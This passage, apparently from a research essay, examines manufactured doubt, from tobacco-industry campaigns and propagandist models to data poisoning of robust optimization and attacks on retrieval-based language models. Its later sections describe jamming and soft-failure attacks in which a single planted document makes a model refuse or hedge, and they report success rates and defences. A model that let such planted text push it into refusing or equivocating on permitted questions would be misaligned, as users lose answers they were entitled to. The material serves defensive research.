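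The campaign's best-known sentence, "Doubt is our product," comes from a 1969 proposal at the same company. Its author argued that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and to establish a controversy. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* suggests that the author may have been Robert Pittman, a marketing supervisor. He proposed cigarette advertisements with added text about health, and the company developed some for its KOOL brand and tested them on focus groups.

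In the proposal, doubt was a first step. A controversy would give the company an opportunity to "put across the real facts", and an accompanying paper listed the first objective as removing the "false conviction" that smoking causes lung cancer. In military terms, this was a plan to use an A-type deception, which increases ambiguity, to prepare the public for an M-type deception, which misleads. A 1972 memo by Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute described a less ambitious strategy. In the passage SourceWatch reproduces, Panzer wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry had followed a "holding strategy" of creating doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it".

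These papers are good evidence of intent but poor evidence of effect. Hill & Knowlton boasted after five and a half years that it had created "an awareness of the doubts and uncertainties", but it was a consultant reporting on its own work. In a 1954 memo reprinted by the Los Angeles Times (1994), the firm measured the success of a press conference by the length of the news stories and the number of radio and television stations they reached, but neither figure shows what anyone believed afterwards.

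### Climate policy

Opponents of climate regulation used similar methods. A memo leaked from the American Petroleum Institute in 1998 set out plans to cultivate scientists whose research supported the industry's position and to give grants for "advocacy on climate science". Bramoullé and Orset (2015), in *Manufacturing Doubt*, call these strategies remarkably similar to those documented for tobacco.

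The sociologists William Freudenburg, Robert Gramling and Debra Davidson argued in 2008 that such campaigns don't need to win the scientific argument. Most scientific findings are probabilistic, so if an agency may act only once the science is certain, its opponents can defeat or postpone most regulations by pointing to the remaining uncertainty. This would work even on a regulator who thought the evidence of harm was very strong, because it relies on the standard of proof.

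### Misleading people with real results

Weatherall and colleagues asked whether a propagandist could, without faking any results, mislead policymakers who update correctly on every result they see. In their simulations, scientists compare treatment A, which everyone knows works half the time, with treatment B, which works either a little more or a little less often. B is in fact better. Scientists who favour B test it in each round, share their results with colleagues and update by Bayes' rule.

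Policymakers run no tests and start out thinking A is probably better. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on every result that favours A and no others.

A calculation shows why this works. Suppose B works 55 percent of the time, or 45 percent if A's supporters are right, and each study has ten patients. A study with $s$ successes and $f$ failures multiplies a policymaker's odds in favour of B by

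$$\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{s-f}$$

On average, a study of B has one more success than failures. But in about 26 percent of studies the failures outnumber the successes, by three on average. If 20 scientists test B, the propagandist has about five such studies to pass on per round, with about 16 excess failures in total. A policymaker who listens to ten of the scientists gets about ten excess successes, so her confidence in B falls with each round. She would have to listen to at least 16 of the 20 for her confidence to rise.

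The simulations showed the same pattern. In many of them, the scientists all became more than 99 percent sure of B, while the policymakers became almost certain of A. Policymakers were harder to mislead when they listened to more scientists or when the scientists ran larger studies. With 100 patients per study instead of ten, the propagandist would still have only about 16 excess failures to pass on. Each scientist would contribute about ten excess successes, so listening to two would be enough to outweigh them.

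Part of the propagandist's advantage comes from repetition, since a policymaker may hear about the same study from both the scientist and the propagandist. If she counted each study once, she would need to listen to nine scientists instead of 16. When Weatherall and colleagues ran the simulations without double counting, the propagandist was weaker but the results were otherwise similar.

The propagandist can also pay for honest studies and publish only those that favour A. This works best when each study is as small as possible. One study of 1,000 patients would almost certainly show that B is better. A thousand studies of one patient each would include about 450 in which B failed, and if the propagandist published only those, B would appear never to have worked.

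Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model can't establish what happened with tobacco, although they think theirs strengthens the historical case. The policymakers in their model also mistakenly treat the propagandist's studies as if nobody had selected them. Suppose a policymaker instead knew that there had been 20 studies and that the propagandist passed on every unfavourable one. She should expect about five unfavourable studies if B works 55 percent of the time, and about ten if it works 45 percent of the time. Receiving five unfavourable studies would therefore make her more confident in B.

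These policymakers end up believing something false, so the simulations are about ordinary deception. The policymakers have no credal sets, and their mistake doesn't come from caution. An adversary who only wanted to keep the other model in a cautious agent's credal set would need far fewer studies.

### How much doubt an industry will buy

Bramoullé and Orset's model also has no ambiguity-averse agents, but its industry aims for a limited amount of doubt. The industry pays for reports claiming that its pollution is harmless, and citizens treat them as independent science. The government then regulates according to what citizens believe. If scientists put the probability of harm at $p$ and the industry issues $m$ reports, citizens put it at

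$$q = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,r^m}$$

where $r$, which is greater than one, measures how strongly each report counts.

In one numerical example, $r$ is about 1.8 and the industry does nothing until scientists think harm is 30 percent likely. After that, it buys just enough reports to keep citizens' belief at 30 percent. This takes about five reports when scientists think harm is 90 percent likely and about seven when they think it is 97 percent likely. Beyond 97 percent, the reports cost more than they are worth, so the industry stops buying them and citizens' belief jumps to match the scientists'.

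The model therefore predicts a long delay while scientists approach agreement, followed by an abrupt change. Bramoullé and Orset think this pattern is consistent with the sudden reversals in industry positions on tobacco and climate, but they did not fit the model to data from either case.

More research can make matters worse. A government that wants citizens to feel safe may fund studies because some of the results will make it easier for the industry to reassure them. Bramoullé and Orset propose an independent funding agency, which would still have to work with a government that follows public opinion. In their example, when scientists start out 90 percent sure of harm, leaving research funding to the government yields about 10 percent of the best achievable welfare, compared with about 53 percent under the agency. The agency does better by funding so much research that the industry has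 little uncertainty left to exploit. When scientists start out 50 percent sure or less, the agency funds almost no research, because a little would do more harm than good.

### Staged disagreement

Journalists can produce similar effects without meaning to. From 1949 to 1987, the U.S. Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to cover controversial topics in a balanced way, and Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used this rule to get its research on air. Weatherall and colleagues simulated a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth because the results favouring B were stronger on average. But they did so more slowly than when the journalist reported two results at random, and balanced reporting never made their beliefs more accurate.

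Experiments suggest that people respond in a similar way. In 2016, Derek Koehler told participants exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and had some of them also read comments from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments distinguished less clearly between issues on which the experts largely agreed and issues on which they were split. Even when the experts strongly agreed, these participants were less likely to think the agreement was enough to guide government policy. A lack of information can't explain the difference, because all participants had the full count.

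Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found in a 2014 survey experiment that even modest scientific dissent reduced Americans' support for environmental policy. Both studies recorded people's opinions soon after they read about a disagreement. They support the idea that a few dissenters can strongly influence the public, but regulators have more time and expertise and face other pressures.

### Why doubt favoured inaction

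Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to restrict smoking. The table shows the cost to society of each choice.

| | Don't regulate | Regulate |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking is harmful | 100 | 10 |
| Smoking is harmless | 0 | 10 |

If the regulator considers only the harmful model, regulating is better under any rule. Suppose an industry campaign persuades the regulator to take the harmless model seriously too. A maxmin regulator still regulates, because the worst case is a cost of 10 with regulation and 100 without it. So does a minimax-regret regulator, whose largest regret is 10 for regulating and 90 for doing nothing. But if not regulating is the status quo, a regulator following the unanimity rule does nothing, because regulation is worse under the harmless model.

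An averaging regulator would regulate as long as the probability of harm was above 10 percent. If it started out 99 percent sure of harm, it would stop regulating only after eleven or twelve typical misleading studies like those in the ten-patient example, with no evidence on the other side. A single admitted model is enough to stop the unanimity regulator from regulating.

The outcome in this example therefore depended on the burden of proof, since the same doubt had no effect on the other two cautious rules. If cigarettes had needed approval before sale, the status quo would have been no sales, and a unanimity regulator with the same two models would have kept them off the market. Michaels and Monforton observe that environmental activists can also exploit uncertainty, by turning the precautionary principle into a demand for certainty that a policy will do no harm, and that this can delay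 measures that would improve people's lives.

A campaign against a maxmin regulator would have to make the worst case of regulation look worse than that of smoking, with a loss of more than 100. The papers that accompanied the 1969 proposal contain something close to this, since one stated objective was to portray criticism of cigarettes as part of a sinister attack on the American free enterprise system.

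Most of the industry's arguments, however, were about proof. Hill & Knowlton advised the companies to emphasize that nobody had established cause and effect, that statistics could not provide the answer and that much more research was needed. None of this implies that smoking is safe. It would make little difference to a regulator who acted on the best evidence currently available, which Michaels and Monforton call the public health paradigm. According to ColdType (2017), a British American Tobacco research chief conceded in 1976 that demanding scientific proof was "always a formula for inaction and delay".

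When smokers sued, cigarette makers demanded stronger evidence to hold themselves responsible than to hold smokers responsible. Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007) reports the historian Robert Proctor's account of their defense. They argued that "everyone knew but no one had proof", so anyone who started smoking in 1962 and later got lung cancer had only themselves to blame.

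The dispute over aspirin labels is a shorter example. By 1980, four studies had found that children with chicken pox or flu were more likely to develop Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness, if they took aspirin. That year, 555 cases were reported, and about one in three of the children died. The Centers for Disease Control considered the studies enough to alert doctors. Manufacturers listed 17 flaws in the studies and asked for more reliable ones. Michaels and Monforton say the manufacturers, with help from the White House budget office, delayed mandatory warning labels by four years. Studies that were enough for an alert were not enough for a mandatory label, although the budget office's involvement shows that the standard of proof was not the only obstacle.

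In a wider comparison cited by Bramoullé and Orset, the European Environment Agency found that governments have ignored correct early warnings much more often than they have acted on false ones. One would expect this if the burden of proof usually falls on those who want to regulate. But the comparison may exaggerate the difference, because people have less opportunity to discover that a product was harmless once a government has removed it.

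### Other reasons for the delay

Tobacco regulation might have been slow even without the campaign. Weatherall and colleagues point out that smoking was part of the culture, including among doctors and legislators, and that the industry made large political contributions. In 1982, the Tobacco Institute asked its sponsors for more money for a political action committee it called "chronically underfunded", according to The Spokesman-Review.

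Some delays depended more on procedure than on doubt. Philip Morris used a strategy it called "sand in the gears" to obstruct the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's risk assessment of second-hand smoke. Landman and Glantz (2009) report that these political and administrative tactics, which Representative Thomas Bliley helped carry out, delayed the assessment by two and a half years.

A legislator who already wanted to do nothing could also have used scientific doubt as an excuse. The doubt would then have made inaction easier to defend without causing it, and resolving it might have changed little. An AI agent has no election campaign to fund or smoking habit to protect. If its software makes it stop whenever two models disagree, planting a second model that disagrees with the first would cause it to stop. The tobacco record is no basis for estimating how often this would happen, because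 nobody can separate the effect of doubt on tobacco policy from the effects of money and politics.

Industries also worked to change the rules for judging their products. Michaels and Monforton argue that the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* let manufacturers keep credible scientists out of court, and that the Data Quality Act gave opponents of regulation another way to magnify scientific disagreements. An adversary who can only add to an agent's doubts cannot change its burden of proof in this way, because the agent's designers set that burden when they choose its status quo and its admission test.

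People have some defences that a simple agent may lack. They can ask who paid for a study and discount it, which is partly why the industry tried to hide its involvement. An agent that admits any sufficiently plausible model without checking its source could be easier to stop than a regulator. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers consult more scientists and consider that someone may have filtered the evidence. A designer could build both habits into an agent.

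These defences take time. The tobacco companies had to maintain doubt for decades while the evidence against them grew, but someone who wants a delivery robot to stop on a footpath may need to maintain it for only a few seconds, which leaves the robot little time to look for more evidence.

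## Poisoned data in distributionally robust optimization

An adversary who can reach an agent's data before the agent starts work has much more time than one who must act while it is working. *Data poisoning* means altering or adding records in the data from which a system learns. Many cautious systems are exposed to it because they build their set of models from data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the main method, usually shortened to DRO. The designer gathers the probability distributions that are consistent with the available information into an *ambiguity set*, then applies the maxmin rule to it, so anyone who changes the data can change the set.

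### A ball around the data

If $\ell(\theta, Z)$ is the loss from decision $\theta$ when the uncertain quantities turn out to be $Z$, DRO solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q \in A}\ E_Q[\ell(\theta, Z)]$$

where $A$ is the ambiguity set. A popular choice for $A$ is a ball around the observed data, containing every distribution within a given *Wasserstein distance* of it. That distance is the least average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, as if each were a heap of earth:

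$$W(P, Q) = \min_{\Pi}\ E_{\Pi}\,\|X - Y\|$$

Here $\Pi$ ranges over the joint distributions in which $X$ follows $P$ and $Y$ follows $Q$. Each one describes a way to move the probability mass of $P$ to form $Q$. Shifting every record by 2 gives a distance of 2, and so does shifting 2 percent of the records by 100. The distance can therefore be the same for a slight drift in all the data and a large change in a small part of it.

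The worst case over such a ball has a simple bound. Farokhi (2020), in *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, shows that it is at most the mean loss plus the radius times the decision's sensitivity, which is the most its loss can change when a record changes by one unit. For an action with benefits instead of losses,

$$\text{guaranteed value} = \text{mean benefit} - \text{sensitivity} \times \text{radius}$$

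A fallback with a fixed value has a sensitivity of zero, so no radius makes it look worse.

The designer wants a radius large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with high probability. Without poisoning, the ball only has to cover sampling error, but that can shrink slowly. In Farokhi's bound, if each record contains ten numbers, halving the sampling term takes 1,024 times as much data. The bound also contains constants that the designer doesn't know, and Farokhi's own experiments simply try several strengths of protection. If a share $\beta$ of the records may be poisoned, the radius has to grow to

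$$\rho = \text{sampling term} + \beta\, W(P, D)$$

where $P$ is the true distribution and $D$ is the distribution of the poisoned records.

### Moving the centre and enlarging the radius

An adversary can lower an action's guaranteed value by moving the centre of the ball or by getting the designer to enlarge it. For example, a delivery company might be deciding whether to send its robots into a new district. The mean benefit of 1,000 trial trips was 3 points. The sensitivity and the radius are both 1, so the guaranteed value is 2, and the company would go ahead because staying out is worth 0.

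An adversary with access to the logs now lowers the benefit of 20 trips, 2 percent of the data, by 100 points each, which brings the mean down to 1. At the old radius the guarantee is 0, the same as staying out. But the true distribution was within 1 of the clean records, and the poisoned records are 2 away from the clean ones, so the old ball may no longer contain it. To be sure of covering it, the designer needs a radius of 3, and the guarantee falls to −2.

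| Records | Mean benefit | Guarantee at radius 1 | Guarantee at radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 trips lowered by 100 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 20 trips raised by 100 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The last row shows why a designer would enlarge the ball. Someone who wants the robots in the district, perhaps to rob them, could raise the benefit of 20 trips. At radius 1 the company would then believe in a guarantee of 4, but at radius 3 the guarantee is 2, which is what the clean data supported. The larger radius keeps an attack of this size from making the company too bold, but it also makes the company easier to freeze. At a fixed radius, the adversary has to lower 21 trips by 100 points each to bring the guarantee below 0. If the designer enlarges the radius to match the attack, 11 trips are enough, because each altered record lowers the guarantee twice, once through the mean and once through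 the radius.

The adversary may not need to alter the logs. A careful designer who believed a false claim that someone had altered 21 trips by 100 points would use a radius of 3.1, and the guarantee on clean data would be −0.1.

Enlarging the radius can also steer the company's choice. Suppose the company could keep to the main road instead, where the mean benefit is 1.5 and the sensitivity is 0.2 because a contract pays most of the fee. At radius 1, the new district has the higher guarantee, 2 against 1.3. Once the radius passes about 1.9, the main road is better, and it stays better than doing nothing until the radius reaches 7.5. An adversary waiting on the main road would therefore want the designer to choose a radius between about 1.9 and 7.5.

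### A larger ball as a defence

Farokhi proposed the Wasserstein ball as protection against poisoning. The method assumes nothing about the adversary's aims, but it does assume a limit on how much the adversary can do, which the designer has to guess. If the adversary can place records arbitrarily far from the real data, even a tiny poisoned share could require an arbitrarily large radius, much as unlimited losses let any amount of epsilon-contamination stop an agent.

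In practice the method amounts to *regularization*, a penalty on large coefficients. Farokhi tested it on data about wine quality, house prices and incomes. In the 1,599 wine records, one attack replaced the inputs of some records with random noise and another set their quality scores to 10. When the poisoned share was large, the penalized models predicted clean test data much better than an unpenalized one. They did worse when there was no poison, which Farokhi attributes to the robust model being more conservative than necessary.

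A predictive model has no option to stop, but it can do something similar by ignoring its inputs and making the same prediction for everyone. If the loss is absolute error and the ball covers changes in the inputs only, the penalty is the radius times the size of the coefficients. Once the radius exceeds the average size of the inputs, the best coefficients are all zero.

Farokhi measured prediction error and did not give any system a fallback or try to make one too cautious. The outlier studies discussed next also measure accuracy or loss, so the claim that poisoning can freeze a DRO agent is inferred from the formulas, not from experiments. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) addresses the related problem of attacks on Bayesian decisions, but an agent with a single posterior has no ambiguity set to enlarge.

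### Which records to distrust

The company in the example would do better to throw out the 20 altered trips than to widen its ball, but DRO tends to give such records more weight. One common form, based on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), trains a model on the share of records it fits worst, to protect groups that ordinary training neglects. Faulty records also fit badly, so they get extra weight too. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) notes the same tendency in a smoother method that doesn't take the strict worst case, and traces it to ambiguity aversion.

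*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the effect on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Two forms of DRO did worse than ordinary training on its 5,049 training records, and their accuracy fluctuated. The researchers then removed the 1,000 records that an ordinary model fitted worst, 200 at a time, retraining the model between rounds, and both forms became accurate and stable. When they randomly flipped 20 percent of the remaining labels, ordinary training did only slightly worse, but DRO became significantly less accurate and stable.

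Their remedy, DORO, drops a fixed share of the worst-fitting records in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. The table shows each model's accuracy, in percent, on the group where it was least accurate. CelebA contains face photographs, and CivilComments contains online comments that the model classifies as toxic or not.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
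| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

These gains depended on information that a designer may not have. Zhai and colleagues selected the best model using validation data labeled with each person's group, and they found selection very hard without those labels. The user also has to choose what share of the data to drop. On CelebA, accuracy for the worst-served group peaked when DORO dropped 0.5 percent and fell when it dropped much more. CelebA's smallest group makes up only about 0.8 percent of the data, so a filter that drops 1 percent could in principle discard the whole group. The outliers were also natural errors or random flips, and an adversary who knew about the filter could choose more damaging ones.

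Filtering assumes that the worst records are false. In the delivery example, it would remove the 20 altered trips and restore the guarantee of 2. But if 20 robots really had lost 97 points each in the district, it would remove those records too. Even with clean, bell-shaped data, filtering makes the action look slightly better than it is. If the standard deviation were 5 points, dropping the worst 2 percent would raise the mean by about 0.25 points. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* describes such a filter as an additional "optimistic" layer, which seems right, and a designer who wanted caution may hesitate to add one.

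Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, change the distance instead. Theirs ignores the share $\varepsilon$ of the probability that would cost most to move, then measures the Wasserstein distance for the rest:

$$W^{\varepsilon}(P, Q) = \min_{P'\,:\ \mathrm{TV}(P', P) \le \varepsilon} W(P', Q)$$

The condition on $P'$ limits *total variation*, so $P'$ may differ from $P$ in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its probability. With $\varepsilon$ at 2 percent, the 20 altered trips no longer add to the distance, so the ball contains the true distribution without a larger radius.

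That isn't enough, because the ball also contains distributions in which the altered trips are genuine. Nietert and colleagues therefore consider only distributions whose spread is within a known limit. If 20 of 1,000 trips lie 100 points from the others, they alone produce a standard deviation of 14. A designer who knew the true standard deviation was at most 5 could rule out any distribution that kept all 20.

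Under that condition, the decision's average loss on clean data exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

$$L\,(\rho + \sqrt{d\,\varepsilon})$$

where $L$ is the sensitivity of the best decision's loss, $d$ is the number of quantities in each record and the data have unit variance. For a single quantity and 2 percent poison, the second term is 0.14 standard deviations, however far away the adversary puts the records. With ordinary Wasserstein DRO there are simple regression problems in which the excess loss grows without limit as the outliers move away. Nietert and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on their bound in general by more than a constant factor. Some damage from poisoning is therefore unavoidable, but the adversary can't increase it indefinitely by inventing wilder records.

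The designer again needs outside knowledge. To match the bound efficiently, the designer must know roughly how much small perturbation the data contain and either the poisoned share or the spread, and knowing this is also enough. Upper limits on these quantities will do, but the guarantee weakens as the limits rise, so an adversary still gains by making the designer fear more poison than there is. The experiments suggest that a moderate overestimate may do little harm. In a regression with 10 percent of the records corrupted, the method had low excess loss whether it allowed for 10 or 20 percent.

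*Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (Bennouna and Van Parys, 2022) also separates small noise, which can affect any record, from a limited share of records that may be entirely wrong. According to Nietert and colleagues, its ambiguity set uses one measure of distance for sampling error and another, the Prokhorov distance, for outliers. They call the method computationally efficient and statistically reliable, but note that Bennouna and Van Parys did not examine whether it was the best possible.

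Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) argue in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that the ambiguity set should not account for poisoning, because poisoning happens before the decision, whereas DRO guards against changes that come after it. A method whose set covers both assumes the worst about which records are false. Li and colleagues prove that Nietert and colleagues' method becomes a variant of CVaR as the radius of its ball shrinks to zero. It then concentrates on the records with the largest losses, which they call the opposite of robust estimation. They also point out that DORO's algorithm has no proven error bound.

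In their own method, the radius covers only later changes, and a robust averaging procedure limits the poison's effect each time the algorithm updates the model's weights. Even if the adversary inspects all the clean records before replacing a share $\varepsilon$ of them, the error is at most of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For the delivery company, this would mean keeping the radius at 1 and estimating the mean at close to 3, so the defence would add little caution. The averaging has to happen at every update. Nietert and colleagues had tried centring an ordinary ball on a filtered estimate and found the results far from optimal. The new guarantee covers only models that predict from a weighted sum of their inputs, with losses that are convex and don't grow too steeply, so it doesn't extend to neural networks.

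### Preferences and plans

Designers now use ambiguity sets to train language models. In *direct preference optimization*, a model learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the one they prefer. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) puts separate Wasserstein balls around the mix of groups in the data, the prompts within each group and the preference labels. Jian and Yang designed it for noisy labels and changing populations, not poisoning, but the radii affect caution in the same way.

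For the labels, a radius of $r$ means that up to a share $r$ of the judgments on a pair could be the other way round. Training normally raises a margin $m$, which measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred answer compared with a reference model. The worst-case loss for a positive margin is

$$\log(1 + e^{-m}) + r\,m$$

For a single pair, this is smallest at $m = \log\frac{1-r}{r}$. The best margin is 2.2 when $r$ is 0.1 and 0.4 when $r$ is 0.4. When $r$ is 0.5 or more, the best margin is zero, so the model stays at its fallback, the reference model. An adversary who got the designers to distrust half of the labels could therefore keep them from teaching the model anything.

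The ball around the mix of groups can give a small group a large weight. If the ball allows 20 percent of the weight to move between groups, a group that supplies 2 percent of the data can have 22 percent of the weight in the worst case. Someone who filled that group's data with contradictory labels would have influence far out of proportion to their share of the data.

Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning should be open to similar attacks. It learns a policy from a fixed log of past decisions and lowers the estimated value of actions that rarely appear in it. For example, an action might have an estimated value of 3, with a deduction of 10 divided by the square root of the number of records. With 100 records, its value after the deduction is 2. An adversary who deleted 90 of them, without falsifying any, would lower that to about −0.2, below a fallback worth 0. This too is a calculation,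 not a reported attack.

Fresh observations can undo some of the damage if the ambiguity set shrinks as they arrive. Choi and Li (2026), in *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions*, designed a planner that shrinks the set this way for uncrewed surveillance aircraft. At each location, the planner starts with a list of *threat prototypes*, such as a radar that transmits continuously or one that only listens. It plans for the worst of them, drops those that the aircraft's observations make implausible, and becomes less cautious as the list gets shorter. In simulations, it collected more information and exposed the aircraft to threats less often than a planner with a fixed ambiguity set or one that relied on a single model.

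Choi and Li mention deceptive radar emissions as a reason for the work, but their model does not let the threat respond to the planner. Each location has one true prototype, and the guarantee holds only while that prototype is still on the list. A threat that did respond could manipulate which prototypes stay on the list. For example, an active radar might transmit during 80 percent of the aircraft's observations and a passive one during 20 percent, with the aircraft starting at even odds and dropping any prototype whose probability falls below 5 percent. If a passive radar transmitted three times in a row, the probability of the passive prototype would fall to 1.5 percent, and the aircraft would drop it and lose the guarantee. If the radar instead alternated between transmitting and staying silent, both prototypes would stay at 20 percent or more, and the aircraft would go on planning for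 the worse of the two however long it watched.

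## Conflicting documents fed to retrieval-based language models

An adversary can poison training data only before the system learns from it. But many language-model systems also retrieve documents each time someone asks a question, which gives the adversary a second opportunity. This design, called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), lets a model use facts that are newer or more specialized than its training data. Companies use it for web search, customer support and questions about their own files.

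### Where an outsider's document enters

A RAG system consists of a collection of documents, a retriever and a language model. The retriever first converts every document into an *embedding*, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, it converts the question in the same way and selects the $k$ documents whose embeddings are closest. A common choice for $k$ is five. The software puts the question and these documents into one prompt, and the language model writes an answer:

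$$\text{answer} = G(q,\ d_1, \dots, d_k)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $d_1$ to $d_k$ are the documents and $G$ is the model. The operator can also give the system a fallback action by instructing the model to say it doesn't know if the documents don't contain the answer.

The operator controls the retriever, the model and the instructions, but often doesn't control the whole document collection, which may include web pages, product reviews or wiki edits. One planted document in a collection of 2.6 million is about 0.00004 percent of it, but if the retriever selects that document as one of five, it makes up a fifth of what the model reads. The delivery company's adversary had to alter about 2 percent of the records to have an effect, while an adversary here needs only one document that closely matches the question.

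### One document that stops an answer

In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) tried to stop RAG systems from answering particular questions by adding a single document for each, which they call *jamming*. A restaurant owner might do this to keep bad reviews out of an automated summary. The attacker could query the system and insert and edit one document, but could not see or change the others. The attacker knew the exact wording of the question, but not which model or retriever the system used.

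The researchers tried to get three kinds of non-answer from the system, which would reply that the documents don't contain enough information, decline because an answer might encourage harm, or decline because an answer would be false or misleading. They took 100 questions from each of two datasets, left out those the system already couldn't answer, and used automated trial and error to build a document for each of the rest. The table gives the share of questions that each model stopped answering, across both datasets, two retrievers and all three kinds of non-answer.

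| Model | Questions jammed |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 58–72% |
| Llama-2 13B | 51–60% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 44–73% |
| Vicuna 7B | 41–54% |
| Vicuna 13B | 31–50% |
| Mistral 7B | 28–45% |

These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest. The documents also worked poorly on models other than the one they were built for. They jammed at most 19 percent of questions on the other models in the table and at most 13 percent on larger models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Documents built directly against three proprietary models jammed one to three questions out of ten.

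Most of the successful documents were close to gibberish, so they can hardly have given the model a competing account of the facts. Shafran and colleagues also had GPT-4 write readable documents. For a question about who owns a Las Vegas hotel, it wrote that the ownership changes often and that the details are frequently secret. Readable documents come much closer to planting doubt, but they were usually less effective than the near-gibberish ones. Those aimed at the "not enough information" reply jammed between 12 and 53 percent of questions.

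Models with higher safety scores were more vulnerable. Llama-2 7B had the best overall score on DecodingTrust, a benchmark of toxicity, privacy and similar properties, and was the easiest to jam. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the benchmark partly rewards reluctance to answer, which jamming exploits. The comparison covers only three models of 7 billion parameters, and the benchmark had tested a modified version of one of them. Reluctance to cause harm can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on Llama-2 7B succeeded nearly as often when they aimed to make the model say it didn't know the answer (61 percent) as when they aimed for a refusal on grounds of harm (67 percent), averaged over the four combinations of dataset and retriever.

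The planted documents contained gibberish, so a filter that measured how predictable each text was could separate them from genuine ones almost perfectly. Rewording the question before retrieval cut the jamming rate to between 2 and 16 percent. Without an attack, rewording made the system fail on 5 to 14 percent of questions, but it also made the system succeed on about as many that it would otherwise have failed. Retrieving ten documents instead of five lowered the jamming rate from 66 to 51 percent on Llama-2 7B and from 39 to 26 percent on Vicuna 7B.

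### Answers that commit to nothing

Users can also tell from an open refusal that something has gone wrong. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied a less conspicuous result, which they call a *soft failure*, where the system writes a fluent, on-topic reply but avoids committing to an answer. When asked where the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place, the system originally answered Bass Lake, California. After the researchers planted a document about contradictory archives, it replied that some references indicate Bass Lake and others Huntington Lake or Lake Arrowhead. It cited an invented standards body to support the claim of inconsistency and advised the user to consult several sources.

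The DEJA method uses a second language model to draft a document and revise it according to how the target system responds. On average, this took three to five rounds and two to three minutes per document. The second model also scored each reply for usefulness from 1 to 5. Scores from 2.0 to 3.5 counted as soft failures, and lower scores as open refusals.

The researchers drew 100 questions from each of three datasets, covering general facts (Natural Questions), questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA) and financial advice (FiQA). For each test, they kept only the 67 to 95 questions that the undisturbed system answered well. They let the retriever return one extra document so that the planted one did not push out an honest one. The table shows the results for one of the two retrievers, with soft failures first and open refusals in brackets.

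| Dataset | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 92% (1%) | 88% (2%) | 82% (0%) |
| FiQA | 98% (0%) | 98% (0%) | 94% (0%) |
| HotpotQA | 80% (14%) | 82% (14%) | 82% (4%) |

Unlike the jamming documents, these documents also worked on other models. Those built against Llama-2 7B produced soft failures on 67 percent of questions with GPT-4.1 mini, 71 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47 percent with Claude 3.5 Haiku, all of which their makers have since replaced. Among newer open models, rates ranged from 41 percent for Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA to 100 percent for Llama-3 8B on FiQA.

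The rates depend somewhat on the judge. GPT-4.1 mini, which both guided the revisions and scored the results, gave the highest soft-failure rate of the four judges compared, 91 percent. The larger GPT-4.1 gave the lowest, 81 percent. Four graduate students scored 50 replies per dataset, and their rates were within 2.5 percentage points of GPT-4.1 mini's.

It is harder to tell how much of the effect came from doubt. The published example of a planted document describes a conflict between sources but also recommends that responses present several perspectives, which is an instruction. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues planted documents that only ordered the model to stay non-committal. These caused fewer soft failures in 17 of 18 tests, and on HotpotQA they mostly made the Llama-2 models refuse outright. Adding a plausible story about disagreement therefore seems to cause more soft failures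 than a bare order does, but nobody has tested the story alone.

Ordinary defences did little. The planted texts were, if anything, more predictable than genuine ones, so a filter for unusual text missed them. Rewording the questions lowered the rate on Natural Questions only from 97 to 91 percent. On Mistral, increasing the number of documents from four to ten raised the rate from 86 to 92 percent.

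Zhang and colleagues also tried three methods that examine the content. Self-RAG is a model trained to criticize its own retrieval and answers, chain-of-verification has the model check and revise its answer, and citation checking tests whether the cited documents support the answer. The table combines soft failures and open refusals because both leave the user without a useful answer.

| Defence | Natural Questions | FiQA | HotpotQA |
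|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 95% | 86% |
| Self-RAG | 76% | 92% | 85% |
| Chain-of-verification | 63% | 77% | 66% |
| Citation checking | 86% | 93% | 87% |

On FiQA, Self-RAG reduced soft failures from 95 to 68 percent but increased open refusals from 0 to 24 percent, so an attacker who only wanted to block the answer would have succeeded almost as often. Citation checking failed because the hedged reply had a source, the planted document.

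A person who reads that the sources differ can open another page. The same reply would stop the delivery robot if it asked such a system whether a footpath was open and the robot's designers had told it to proceed only on a definite answer. Zhang and colleagues tested question answering. They expect similar effects in other tasks but leave those experiments to future work.

### Planting a false answer instead

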